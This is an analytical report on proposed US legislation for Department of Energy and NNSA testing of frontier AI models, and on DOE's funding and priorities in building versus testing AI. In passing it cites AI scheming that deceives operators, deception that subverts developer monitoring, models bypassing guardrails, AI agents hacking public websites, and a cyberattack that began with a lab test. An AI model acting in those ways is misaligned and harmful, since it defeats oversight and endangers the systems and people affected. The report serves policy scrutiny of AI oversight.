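U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) applies to any AI system that took more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) to train. A computer doing a billion billion calculations a second, the speed Oak Ridge's Frontier is known for, would take just over three years to do that many. AI companies finish sooner by running huge numbers of specialised chips at once.

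A company can estimate the computing power needed to train a model before training starts, but nobody knows what the model can do until someone tests it. However, Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* points out that some high-risk systems might fall below the threshold. The trillion-parameter definition in the Department of Energy AI Act had the same problem. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by a joint resolution that became law, so updating the threshold would be about as hard as passing a new bill.

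The duties apply to anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The bill sets no minimum company size, so a small firm that substantially modified a large downloaded model would have the same duties as the company that trained it. A company also counts as a developer once it takes steps to start a training run. But the bill does not explicitly require the company to tell DOE about the run, and DOE can request only models it knows about.

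### What developers must hand over

Developers would have to take part in DOE's testing programme and, on request, supply the materials it needs. These may include the model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and detailed information about its design and training. With the weights, DOE could fine-tune a model and see what it does without its safeguards. At present, each company decides whether to allow that.

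Coyle (2025), in a commentary in *Review*, objects that the bill does not limit DOE's freedom to share this information with others or release it under the Freedom of Information Act. The worry about release is probably overstated, because that act already exempts trade secrets and confidential business information. The worry about sharing is more serious, because a company might accept that DOE's testers need its weights but still want to know which other agencies could get a copy.

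### Taking part is enough

Under the bill, a developer may not deploy a covered system unless it is taking part in the programme and has supplied what DOE requested. DOE would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found, but the bill sets no pass mark, so the developer could release the system immediately after receiving the report.

DOE would have nothing to approve under the bill, which summaries tend to miss. Biometric Update describes the arrangement as "pre-market approvals". FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* accurately reports that systems would be sidelined until the developer had demonstrated compliance, but a reader could easily take that to mean passing a test.

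However, the bill does not define "participate". DOE might argue that a company has not participated until the tests are finished. Because DOE has no deadline for finishing them, the company would then have to wait for an unknown length of time. The company could reply that the bill grants rule-making power only over the definition of a covered system, and a court might have to decide.

The definition of "deploy" covers releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", including through open-source releases. A company that uses a model only for its own work has not deployed it. This is a large gap, because a model can do damage before anyone releases it. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes a July 2026 cyberattack that began with a test at OpenAI and hit Hugging Face, a company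 that hosts AI models. The ban on deployment would not have prevented that test. The duty to hand over materials does apply to unreleased models, so DOE could have examined the model before the test if it had known to ask. A company might still argue that a model it never intends to sell is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce".

In another respect, the definition of deployment is too broad. Read literally, it covers giving an independent evaluator access to an unreleased model, so the developer would have to join DOE's programme before letting anyone else check the model.

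The fine is at least $1 million per day of violation, with no maximum. It applies to developers that refuse to take part, withhold materials, or release a model while out of compliance. According to Biometric Update, the fine is high enough to hurt even the largest companies. The minimum alone might not hurt them, since it comes to $365 million a year, or about 0.7% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales. The bill does not specify who would set the fine or how a company could appeal.

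### The tests and the plan for Congress

DOE would have 90 days to set up the programme, which would offer standardised and classified tests to estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, the risk that an adversary turns the system into a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming (deceiving the system's designers or operators). It also covers "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

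Some of these definitions need work. A loss-of-control scenario includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", even if no one is harmed, so a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200 would qualify. Erosion of the labour market, by contrast, depends on how millions of employers use AI, so no red team could measure it by testing one model.

The instructions on method are better. DOE's red teams must have expertise comparable to that of sophisticated attackers, and their techniques must match or exceed the jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) expected in the real world. Where feasible, DOE must also arrange blind evaluations and classified assessments by independent third parties. The third-party assessments would partly answer the complaint that nobody outside the government can check its tests of AI models for nuclear risks.

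The bill does not mention the national laboratories. The laboratories are the obvious place for the work, but DOE could also hire contractors or set up a new office at headquarters. The bill provides no money either. The Department of Energy AI Act of 2024 began with a large sum for FASST, but it reserved none for evaluation.

An enacted law also complicates the use of the weapons laboratories, because it restricts NNSA's funds for AI research and development to its nuclear security missions, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. NNSA could probably still test whether AI models help people develop nuclear weapons, but it would have trouble paying for research on deception or job losses. Other parts of DOE can set up their own national security AI programmes.

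The Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of the bill becoming law. If DOE took the full 90 days to start, it would have nine months to test models, analyse the results and write the plan. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements, and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing continuously. DOE would update it at least once a year.

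The programme must also develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". Biometric Update calls this perhaps the most controversial clause. The clause would not allow DOE to take over a company, but a developer might be less willing to share its weights and training methods with a department that was also studying how to nationalise it.

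The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. The sunset clause does not mention the ban on deployment, which is in a different section. Read literally, the bill would then require developers to take part in a programme that no longer existed. The same problem arises in the first 90 days, because the ban has no starting date of its own. These mistakes are easy to fix, but a committee would have to take up the bill first.

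### The ATOMIC Act

The *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would direct NNSA, through the Secretary of Energy, to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program.

The national laboratories would be central to this programme. *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) explains that the laboratories would test whether advanced AI systems generate sensitive nuclear information, bypass safety guardrails, behave deceptively, or act unpredictably in high-stakes settings. The programme would also help develop technical standards and ways to contain and reduce the risks.

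Deseret News lists the five things that the bill counts as an "AI nuclear incident":

- generating information or help that is likely to serve someone unlawfully developing, acquiring or using a nuclear weapon or nuclear material
- generating Restricted Data
- losing control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities
- a foreign adversary or terrorist organisation gaining unauthorised access to a system, manipulating it or interfering with it
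- scheming that relates to nuclear weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles

The first two are close to what NNSA already looked for in Claude. The second is stricter because it does not depend on the user's intent. If a curious student got a model to work out a secret detail of weapon design, that would count as an incident, even if the student had no plans to build anything.

The third concerns AI that helps to run nuclear systems, and testing a general-purpose chatbot would reveal little about it. Jacobs introduced the bill by saying that no one wants another Three Mile Island, where a commercial power reactor had an accident in 1979. The comparison fits an NNSA programme poorly, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees commercial reactors.

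Accounts differ on which companies the bill covers. Jacobs's statement and *Rep. Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act to Strengthen AI Nuclear Security*, from Maloy's office, both limit it to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. Deseret News reports that it would cover a company that had either invested $2 billion or used an enormous amount of computing power for training.

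Deseret News also reports that the bill defines advanced AI by the same figure as S. 2938, 10^26 operations. (It gives this as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed rather than the total computation used in training.) The accounts may therefore be compatible, with the compute figure determining which systems NNSA tests and the $2 billion determining which companies have to submit them. A company would then need to meet both conditions. If computing power is instead an alternative test, the bill would also reach a newer company that had spent $1 billion and trained one very large model.

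Andrew Caprio, a member of Maloy's staff, told Deseret News that testing the largest developers would in effect test smaller ones too, because many smaller companies train their models on the answers of bigger companies' models. He is partly right, since a model trained that way may pick up some of the same knowledge, but it may not have the same safeguards. If testers find that Claude refuses a dangerous request, they still won't know whether a model trained on Claude's answers would refuse it.

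### The two bills compared

| | S. 2938 | ATOMIC Act |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 29 September 2025 | 27 July 2026 |
| Run by | DOE | NNSA, through the Secretary of Energy |
| Risks | Loss of control, weapons, infrastructure, scheming, civil liberties, competition and jobs | Nuclear only |
| Companies covered | Any developer of a system above 10^26 operations | Developers that have invested $2 billion in five years (accounts differ on whether compute is an alternative) |
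| National laboratories | Not mentioned | Carry out the tests |
| What developers provide | Code, data, weights and other details, on request | Secure access and technical information |
| Ban on release | Yes, for developers that do not take part | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Fines | At least $1 million a day | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Trade secrets | No specific protection | Protected, according to the sponsors |
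| First report to Congress | Within 360 days | Within one year |
| Duration | Seven years | Seven years |

The ATOMIC Act is the less strict bill. Caprio described it as research and "not putting guardrails on it", and expected lawmakers to discuss guardrails later. If it has no penalty, it would be only weakly compulsory, because a company that refused testing would break the law without an obvious consequence.

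### An example

Suppose both bills are law and both programmes are running. A company that has invested $3 billion in AI trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and finishes on 1 March. It uses the model internally until the end of May and releases it on 1 June.

**During training**, S. 2938 would treat the company as a developer because it has started a training run. The company would have to take part in DOE's programme and answer any requests, but DOE may not know about the run and would have no finished model to test. The ATOMIC Act would probably cover the company because of its $3 billion investment, but neither the sponsors nor Deseret News describes any duty during training.

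**From March to May**, the company has not yet deployed the model, so S. 2938 does not restrict how the company uses it. Its engineers could have the model write code or run other AI agents. But if DOE asks for the weights on 1 March, the company must still supply them, and refusing for all three months would cost it at least $92 million. The ATOMIC Act would require the company to give NNSA secure access for nuclear tests, but it is unclear whether NNSA could demand this while the model was still internal.

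S. 2938 allows the release on 1 June if the company has taken part and supplied everything DOE asked for. The company can go ahead even if DOE's tests are unfinished or have found that the model deceives its operators, unless DOE successfully argues that taking part means waiting for the result. If the company is out of compliance, the release is illegal and the fines continue. Deseret News reports that Maloy wants nuclear-related testing done before public deployment, but it does not mention a power to stop a release.

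After the model's release, DOE would include what it had learned in its next annual update to Congress, and NNSA would do the same for nuclear risks. Congress could then pass a stricter law, but the model would already have been in use for months.

### DOE or NIST?

Other bills would leave most testing with the Department of Commerce. The fullest is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would give the centre now called CAISSI a basis in law, under its earlier name. The centre would evaluate American and foreign AI systems, develop voluntary standards, and examine safeguards against the use of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Secretary of Commerce would consult the Secretary of Energy when setting it up.

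The draft relies for much of the checking on licensed private organisations, which would audit developers and assess whether they were managing catastrophic risks adequately. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a model's help with a nuclear weapon. This is a much clearer target than the adverse incidents in S. 2938. The draft uses the same threshold of 10^26 as that bill, but it avoids two of the bill's drafting problems by counting the computing power for later fine-tuning and by not treating an outside assessor's access as deployment.

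Obernolte and Trahan introduced the main oversight provisions as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's monitoring is a critical safety incident, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it. A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would set up "a center on artificial intelligence" by amending the same 2020 law as the June draft, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9363 (119th) Legislative Design*.

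The case for DOE is strongest on nuclear weapons. Maloy argues that the leading nuclear security experts already work at the laboratories and that NIST would need years to build similar expertise.

The case for NIST is that most of the subjects S. 2938 covers have little to do with nuclear secrets. NIST's testing centre already has agreements with large developers, and it can publish more of its results because more of its work is unclassified. DOE has a conflict of interest because it builds AI in partnership with companies it would test, whereas NIST sets standards for many industries without building their products. NIST has also joined the Genesis Mission, but it has much less at stake in it than DOE does.

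One weakness of the NIST option is that, under the June draft, the centre would depend on voluntary cooperation for much of its information. Biometric Update suggests a third option, a new independent commission. A commission would avoid DOE's conflict of interest, but it would have to recruit its own experts and would still need NNSA for anything involving Restricted Data.

The most sensible arrangement would probably keep roughly the existing voluntary division, with nuclear tests at NNSA and most others at CAISI, and add a law requiring companies to cooperate with both. The ATOMIC Act fits this division. S. 2938 puts DOE in charge of testing on every subject and does not mention Commerce, so the two departments could ask the same company for the same model and run overlapping tests on it.

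### Cost, delay, staffing and theft

Testing every large model for seven years would be expensive. DOE would have to pay for S. 2938 from its existing budget unless Congress appropriated more, so money for red teams would come from other DOE programs. The sponsors' summary of the ATOMIC Act does not mention funding. Congress could appropriate money for the testing or charge developers a fee, though a fee would make DOE's testers partly dependent on the companies they test.

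Staffing may be harder to fix. Few people understand both weapon design and language models, and those who do are also needed to maintain the stockpile. If five companies each released four covered models a year, NNSA would have to test 20, or about one every two and a half weeks. It could keep up by using automated tests and saving its experts for the most capable models, but the ATOMIC Act's broader questions about deception would need more human attention.

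House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with heavy regulation. As written, S. 2938 would delay releases very little, since a developer need not wait for a result. The more likely problem is that DOE's findings would arrive too late to matter. A firm deadline, such as 45 days for an initial result, would help both sides, because companies would know when to expect the result and DOE would have to produce it on time.

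The risk of model weights being stolen is the most serious objection to S. 2938. If DOE held weights from every leading developer, a spy could steal several companies' most valuable property from one place. Congress is already worried about spying at DOE sites. The Washington Times (2025) reported on a bill that would bar citizens of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia from the non-public areas of DOE facilities. Such a ban would do little to stop a remote hacker or a bribed employee.

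The risk depends on how DOE runs the tests. For unclassified questions, testers could use the model on the company's own computers without receiving the weights. For questions that contain Restricted Data, the company would have to move the model to a classified computer, as OpenAI did with o3 at Los Alamos. DOE could also delete each model after testing, but it would have to request the model again to check an earlier result. The ATOMIC Act's "secure access" seems more flexible than a right to demand weights.

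Any test before release is also limited in what it can show. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update, wants Congress to combine such testing with reports of harmful incidents after release, so that the government can respond to them. S. 2938 provides for annual updates and defines incidents at length, but it has no system for reporting them.

### Where the bills stand

In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on S. 2938. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their argument that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." They pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents had hacked into public websites and systems. A week earlier, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly warned about existential risks from the companies' products.

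Senators had also complained about the voluntary system. In August, Mark Warner and four Democratic colleagues asked the administration to explain its "opaque" standards for judging a model's risk to national security (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A law with published criteria would address that complaint, though S. 2938 would let DOE set most of the criteria.

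The letter does not appear to have led to a vote. Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before its six-week recess, which lasted until after the November election, and Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress. At the end of September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that only one AI measure, on electricity costs, had a plausible chance before the election.

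S. 2938 also competes with other proposals. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. S. 2938 does not include the power to block models. A House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which has had S. 2938 since its introduction, has proposed a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

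LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the Senate bill since its referral to committee in September 2025. The ATOMIC Act went to the House Science Committee, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026). AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* lists one cosponsor and no action since the bill's introduction. Both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Their sponsors could correct the drafting and reintroduce them in the next Congress under new numbers.

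## Whether the laboratories' AI work moved from testing to building

DOE has put much more money and attention into building AI since 2024, but it does not seem to have stopped testing companies' models. In its budget requests for both 2026 and 2027, NNSA included work on how AI could help an adversary with nuclear weapons and asked Congress for more money for the programme responsible. Building has grown much faster. In the 2027 request, a new office for AI supercomputers would receive six times as much as that whole programme. The laboratories were also building AI long before anyone asked them to test it, so the testing that began in 2023 and 2024 added to their usual work and never made up most of it.

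### What would count as a shift

A shift from testing to building could mean that DOE cut its testing and moved the people and money to other AI work, in which case the government knows less about dangerous models than it used to. It could also mean that testing stayed about the same size while building grew. The government may then know as much as before, although a fixed amount of testing covers less each year as companies release more models and the models can do more.

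The evidence on whether the work shifted from testing to building comes from official duties, funding, offices and staff, published results, and what senior officials talk about. Funding and staff are the best measures because they are closest to the work. Published results are a poor measure because NNSA has not released its nuclear findings under either President, so outsiders could not tell a year with no tests from a year with many.

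### Duties on paper

DOE's main AI plans gave the testing of dangerous models less space each time between 2024 and late 2025.

| Document | Date | Place of safety and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| FASST proposal | May to July 2024 | In the name of one of the four parts, as research aims without a list of tests |
| DOE AI Strategy | October 2025 | NNSA's red teaming is a past achievement, and the goals concern DOE's own AI |
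| Genesis Mission order | November 2025 | No rules on how the AI behaves, and "evaluation" means measuring the programme's progress |

The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) sets goals in six areas: infrastructure, data, research, workforce, governance and resource tracking. None of the goals is to test outside models for dangerous abilities. The strategy mentions NNSA's red teaming, which examines how a model could help a terrorist group or a state with a young weapons programme, only under "recent achievements" in research. The research objectives that follow include combining AI with quantum computing, improving data centres and using AI to process funding applications faster.

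The goals do include some evaluation of AI that DOE builds or uses. The department promises stricter checks on riskier uses, a standard way to evaluate its own systems, and secure testing facilities that researchers can apply to use.

The strategy is weaker evidence of a retreat than it looks. It follows White House guidance on how agencies should use AI themselves, so companies' models were never its main subject. The two executive orders make a fairer comparison, because each set DOE's main AI task for its time. They show a clear shift from building tests for weapons risks in 2023 to building a platform for science in 2025.

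DOE still claims testing as part of its AI work, however. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), its main web page on the subject, opened with the Genesis Mission after an update in May 2026. Much further down, DOE still writes that it is "leading the way" in adversarial testing of AI models, particularly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. That sentence may date from November 2024, when the page first appeared, but DOE kept it when it added the Genesis Mission.

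### The money

NNSA has no separate budget line for AI testing. The work is part of Nuclear Threat Science, a programme that also studies improvised nuclear devices, stolen foreign weapons and the behaviour of explosives and nuclear materials. The programme's budget is an upper limit on what it can spend on AI testing, and actual spending is probably much lower.

The figures below come from three of the Department of Energy's budget requests to Congress for fiscal year 2027: *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* and *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

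| Budget line | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Threat Science, including NNSA's AI testing | $148 million | $148 million | $200 million |
| Advanced Scientific Computing Research | $1,036 million | $1,116 million | $1,104 million |
| Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum | None | None | $1,200 million |
| Office of Science in total, including the computing research | $8,240 million | $8,250 million | $7,139 million |

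Nuclear Threat Science also received $148 million in 2024. Biden's October 2024 memorandum asked NNSA for a permanent testing service, but the programme's budget did not grow to pay for it. NNSA must have either cut other work to fund the service or built less than Biden asked for.

In the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), the Trump administration asked for $190.5 million for the programme, a rise of 29%. Congress kept the budget at $148 million. The administration then asked for a 35% rise for 2027, and Congress had not yet settled that year's spending in late 2026.

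It is unclear how much of either increase was for AI. In the 2026 request, NNSA wanted to "maintain" its framework for assessing how AI could advance an adversary's nuclear capability. In the 2027 request, it wanted to "advance" the framework and to study whether AI tools combined with publicly available computer codes could undermine the current rules for protecting nuclear information. NNSA therefore planned to expand its AI work somewhat, but the 2027 increase would also pay for experiments on materials, security reviews of new reactors and predictions about other countries' weapons.

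Building receives much more money than testing, even allowing for the non-AI work in its budget lines. The computing research programme had about seven times as much money as Nuclear Threat Science in 2025. Under the 2027 request, that programme and the new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum would together have more than eleven times as much. The new office's $1.2 billion is for AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, related infrastructure and running the Genesis Mission. DOE does not mention testing models for safety anywhere in that request.

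The clearest financial shift is from other science to AI, and most of this money would not come from testing. Clare Zhang of the American Institute of Physics reports in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (2026) that the Office of Science would lose $1.1 billion, almost exactly what the new office would gain. Biological and environmental research would lose more than half its budget. According to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, the offices under DOE's under secretary for science would together receive $116 million more than in 2026.

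Genesis is also partly a new name for older work. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) announced the programme's first big round of funding, more than $320 million. But most Genesis money comes from DOE's regular budget and supports efforts that were already under way, according to the Institute for Progress' *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*. The totals that officials announce therefore overstate how much building has grown.

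These figures leave out the grid testbeds, which another DOE office runs, and any secret spending.

### Offices and staff

The Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies had been the centre of DOE's AI policy. Helena Fu ran it when DOE proposed FASST, and it brought together work at all 17 laboratories to inform policymakers, according to Latitude Media's *The Department of Energy is reorganizing*. In the October 2025 strategy, it was one of three leaders of DOE's AI governance.

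The office's name disappeared a month later in a reorganisation that DOE announced on 20 November 2025, four days before Trump signed the Genesis order. McKenzie (2025), in *DOE Creates New Fusion Office as Part of Major Reorganization*, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) both reported that it had become the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps. The American Nuclear Society's *The DOE reorganization’s impact on nuclear* describes it only as no longer listed, and FedScoop suggested that the new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum might have taken over some of its functions. These accounts are compatible if DOE renamed the office and gave part of its work to the new AI and quantum office.

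A former senior manager in the Office of Science told the journalist Adrian Cho that the new offices might be a "performative" gesture to show support for the White House's priorities. Still, somebody has to coordinate testing across the laboratories and with the Commerce Department, and DOE does not appear to have announced who does this now.

The reorganisation probably had little effect on the testers, because they work for NNSA and its laboratories, and Holland & Knight found no significant change to NNSA. In both the 2026 and 2027 requests, NNSA planned to "develop and retain experts" in nuclear science who could evaluate frontier models quickly. It does not publish how many it has, so outsiders cannot tell whether the team has grown or shrunk, or whether some members now work on Genesis.

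### The case that the agenda tilted

The best evidence for a shift towards building is what Congress and the White House chose to fund. In 2025 Congress gave NNSA $115 million "to accelerate nuclear national security missions through AI", which the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists in the weapons budget. For 2026 Congress rejected the extra $43 million that NNSA wanted for Nuclear Threat Science, the programme that assesses the dangers of AI.

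Weapons work as a whole is growing quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* shows a requested rise of 35% for weapons and 1% for the account that includes nonproliferation and counterterrorism. Within that account, NNSA wants to cut nonproliferation programmes by 10% and raise counterterrorism and incident response, which includes AI testing, by 29%, according to the Department of Energy's *National Nuclear Security Administration / Overview FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

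Senior officials have also changed what they talk about. In September 2023 Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk told Congress that DOE could play "an incredibly important role" in assessing and red-teaming AI models. Darío Gil, who runs DOE's part of Genesis, has talked mostly about scientific discovery. He told FedScoop that Genesis has had a "red-team, blue-team element" from the first day, but he meant simulated cyberattacks on the programme's own systems. Such exercises protect the platform from hackers but would not reveal whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

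Legislators did not press Gil much on that question either. At a House hearing on Genesis in December 2025, they asked whether the plan was feasible and whether it would protect privacy and include a range of partners, according to MeriTalk. Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat, raised the cuts to DOE's budget.

Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* found that seven of DOE's 26 original Genesis challenges concerned nuclear weapons and national security. Several of these would use AI to reduce other dangers, for example by detecting smuggled nuclear material or tracing its origin, but they do not examine the dangers of AI itself. Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI, who once worked at Livermore, warned in the article that faster science could produce dangerous results, such as a route to a biological weapon. Sokhansanj wants DOE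 to spend some Genesis resources on countermeasures and cybersecurity. Even 5% of the new office's requested budget would be $60 million, more than the entire increase NNSA requested for Nuclear Threat Science in 2027.

People who describe a shift from testing to building usually mean the whole administration. When senators proposed mandatory testing at DOE in September 2025, FedScoop wrote that Trump was moving away from his predecessor's "safety-centered approach". By May 2026 the White House was turning back towards safety, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), but the new testing agreements were with the Department of Commerce. DOE's lower profile in testing might therefore mean that another department is doing more of it.

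Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has the right expertise but lacks money, authority and influence. The centre played only a marginal role in the administration's decisions to put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and to delay OpenAI's GPT 5.6.

### The case that it was always about building

There is little sign that the laboratories' AI work was balanced between testing and building to begin with. In August 2023, two months before Biden's order on AI, the laboratories were preparing to ask Congress for an AI programme that might cost billions of dollars. *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress* (Taylor, 2023) describes the programme's purpose as developing AI tools for science and security. DOE had not yet taken an official position, so the idea came from the laboratories and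 not from any President.

That December, six weeks after Biden had ordered DOE to build tests for weapons risks, Fu testified before a House committee. The section of the testimony on DOE's AI work began with energy-efficient computers and clean energy (Fu, 2023). FASST followed the same pattern the next year, as it was mainly a plan to build models.

On this view, the change from Biden to Trump mostly affected how the laboratories described their plan, which was to train large scientific models on their own data, using their own computers. Under Biden they called the plan safe and trustworthy, and under Trump they compared it to the Manhattan Project. Rick Stevens argued for the Biden-era version and helped design the one under Trump.

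This explains the laboratories' building work well but their testing less well, because Biden's orders did more than change the language. NNSA started red-teaming Claude in April 2024, and no laboratory had done anything like it before. The laboratories may always have preferred building, but for about a year the White House was also pushing them hard to test. The main change in 2025 was in that pressure.

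### Whether building helps testing

DOE officials have long presented building and testing AI as complementary. At the same 2023 hearing, Turk argued that DOE's computers could train advanced models and that the department could develop ways to assess them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach* (2023). Someone who has trained a large model knows how it can fail and where to look for hidden abilities. A supercomputer used to train a model can later run millions of test questions.

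According to DOE's 2025 strategy, NNSA is building models for nuclear nonproliferation that can work with several kinds of data and are "critical for assessing nuclear-related risks of external proprietary models". The strategy does not explain how they would help. One possibility is that a model trained on classified information could grade a commercial model's answers on a classified computer, saving a great deal of time for the few people who can grade them by hand. If such a model works well, money spent on building it also supports testing.

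Oak Ridge's AI security centre is another example, because its automated attack tool, Photon, runs on a supercomputer that DOE built for science. In GovCIO's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*, Edmon Begoli, who leads the centre, said that human assessments take months, while an operator may need to deploy a system within a month. Testing on that scale would be impractical without a very large computer.

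Staff are harder to share between building and testing than computers are. Few people have the right knowledge for either job, and a weapons physicist who spends a month training a scientific model cannot spend that month red-teaming Claude. The argument is therefore strongest if DOE reserves some staff and computer time for testing. DOE has not announced that it will reserve time on the Genesis supercomputers for this purpose, and it does not publish how many hours laboratory staff and machines spend on building and testing.

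### Whether the testing is out of sight

Some testing has almost certainly continued in secret. In its 2027 request, NNSA planned evaluations of frontier models "at appropriate classification levels". It also promised to inform decision-makers about how open and proprietary language models might affect nuclear security. Officials wrote this more than a year after Trump revoked Biden's order, when they had little political reason to exaggerate their interest in AI safety.

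However, a budget request only describes planned work, so it does not establish how many models NNSA tested in 2026, if any. Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology may also have ended NNSA's best-known testing partnership in mid-2026.

This view is hard to disprove because secrecy can explain almost any gap in the public record, but the budget puts some limit on how much secret work is plausible. Nuclear Threat Science had no more money in 2026 than in 2025, so a large secret expansion would have needed cuts elsewhere in the programme or money from another source, such as the intelligence agencies. The figures fit steady, modest testing better than a collapse or a large expansion.

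NNSA could settle most of the question without revealing anything about weapons by publishing how many models it tested each year, how many of them were unreleased, and how many people did the work.

### Promoting and judging the same technology

The Department of Energy (DOE) buys companies' AI models, builds new ones with the companies' help, and tests models for nuclear risk. DOE's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* names Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among its Genesis partners. All four companies, or their AI divisions, also have agreements with the Department of Commerce that let the government test their models.

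This could cause trouble even if nobody falsifies a result. Suppose that a week before a laboratory plans to install a partner's new model, NNSA's testers find that it gives useful answers about weapon design. They might call the finding preliminary and repeat the test, or raise it privately with the company before telling the White House. Each decision would be reasonable, but together they could delay a warning by months. Because the results are secret, no outsider would notice the delay.

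The federal government has faced a similar problem with nuclear power. In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage the use of nuclear power and to regulate its safety, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*. An official history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls this a "statutory conflict of interest". President Ford signed a law to break up the Atomic Energy Commission on 11 October 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) explains that regulation went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while research went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of DOE in 1977. The national laboratories went with the research. DOE therefore descends from the part of the old commission that Congress separated from safety regulation.

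In an essay on AI policy, de La Bruyère and Picarsic (2025) use the Atomic Energy Commission as a model, emphasising that the 1954 law put commercial nuclear power under central federal oversight, including by a single regulator. The Commission's break-up twenty years later suggests that if this arrangement is copied for AI, the single regulator should not also be responsible for the industry's success.

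The comparison is limited because the old commission could refuse to license a reactor, while DOE cannot stop a company from releasing a model. A biased DOE test would do less direct harm than a biased licensing decision, though it could still give the White House false confidence. The risk would grow if Congress passed a bill that made DOE's testing compulsory or used its results to decide which models companies could sell.

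DOE also partly separates testing from building. NNSA's counterterrorism staff run the nuclear-risk tests, and the under secretary for science runs Genesis. The separation is incomplete, because NNSA is itself a large user of AI for weapons work, the same laboratories do both testing and building, and everyone answers to the Secretary of Energy. The testers also have some reason to err the other way and exaggerate what a model can do, because a counterterrorism office can justify a larger budget by finding more threats. It is hard to tell which pressure is stronger.

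The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* describes DOE and the Department of Defense as "incentivized to expedite AI adoption". It is about radiation limits and the power supply for data centres, but its point about incentives applies at least as well to judging AI. Even a separate regulator can lose its independence if a President wants faster approvals, and the institute complains that Trump's 2025 orders reduced the independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

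Devanney defends the old arrangement in *Conflict of interest yes please*, a blog post about nuclear power, arguing that an agency with both jobs has to weigh safety against the benefits of cheap electricity. He points out that the commission's plants of the late 1960s produced some of the cheapest electricity ever and, by his account, harmed no member of the public. A regulator responsible only for safety has no reason to approve anything risky, however useful it is. This is a fair worry about agencies with a veto, but it is less relevant to DOE's AI tests, because a tester that can only report what it finds cannot block a useful product.

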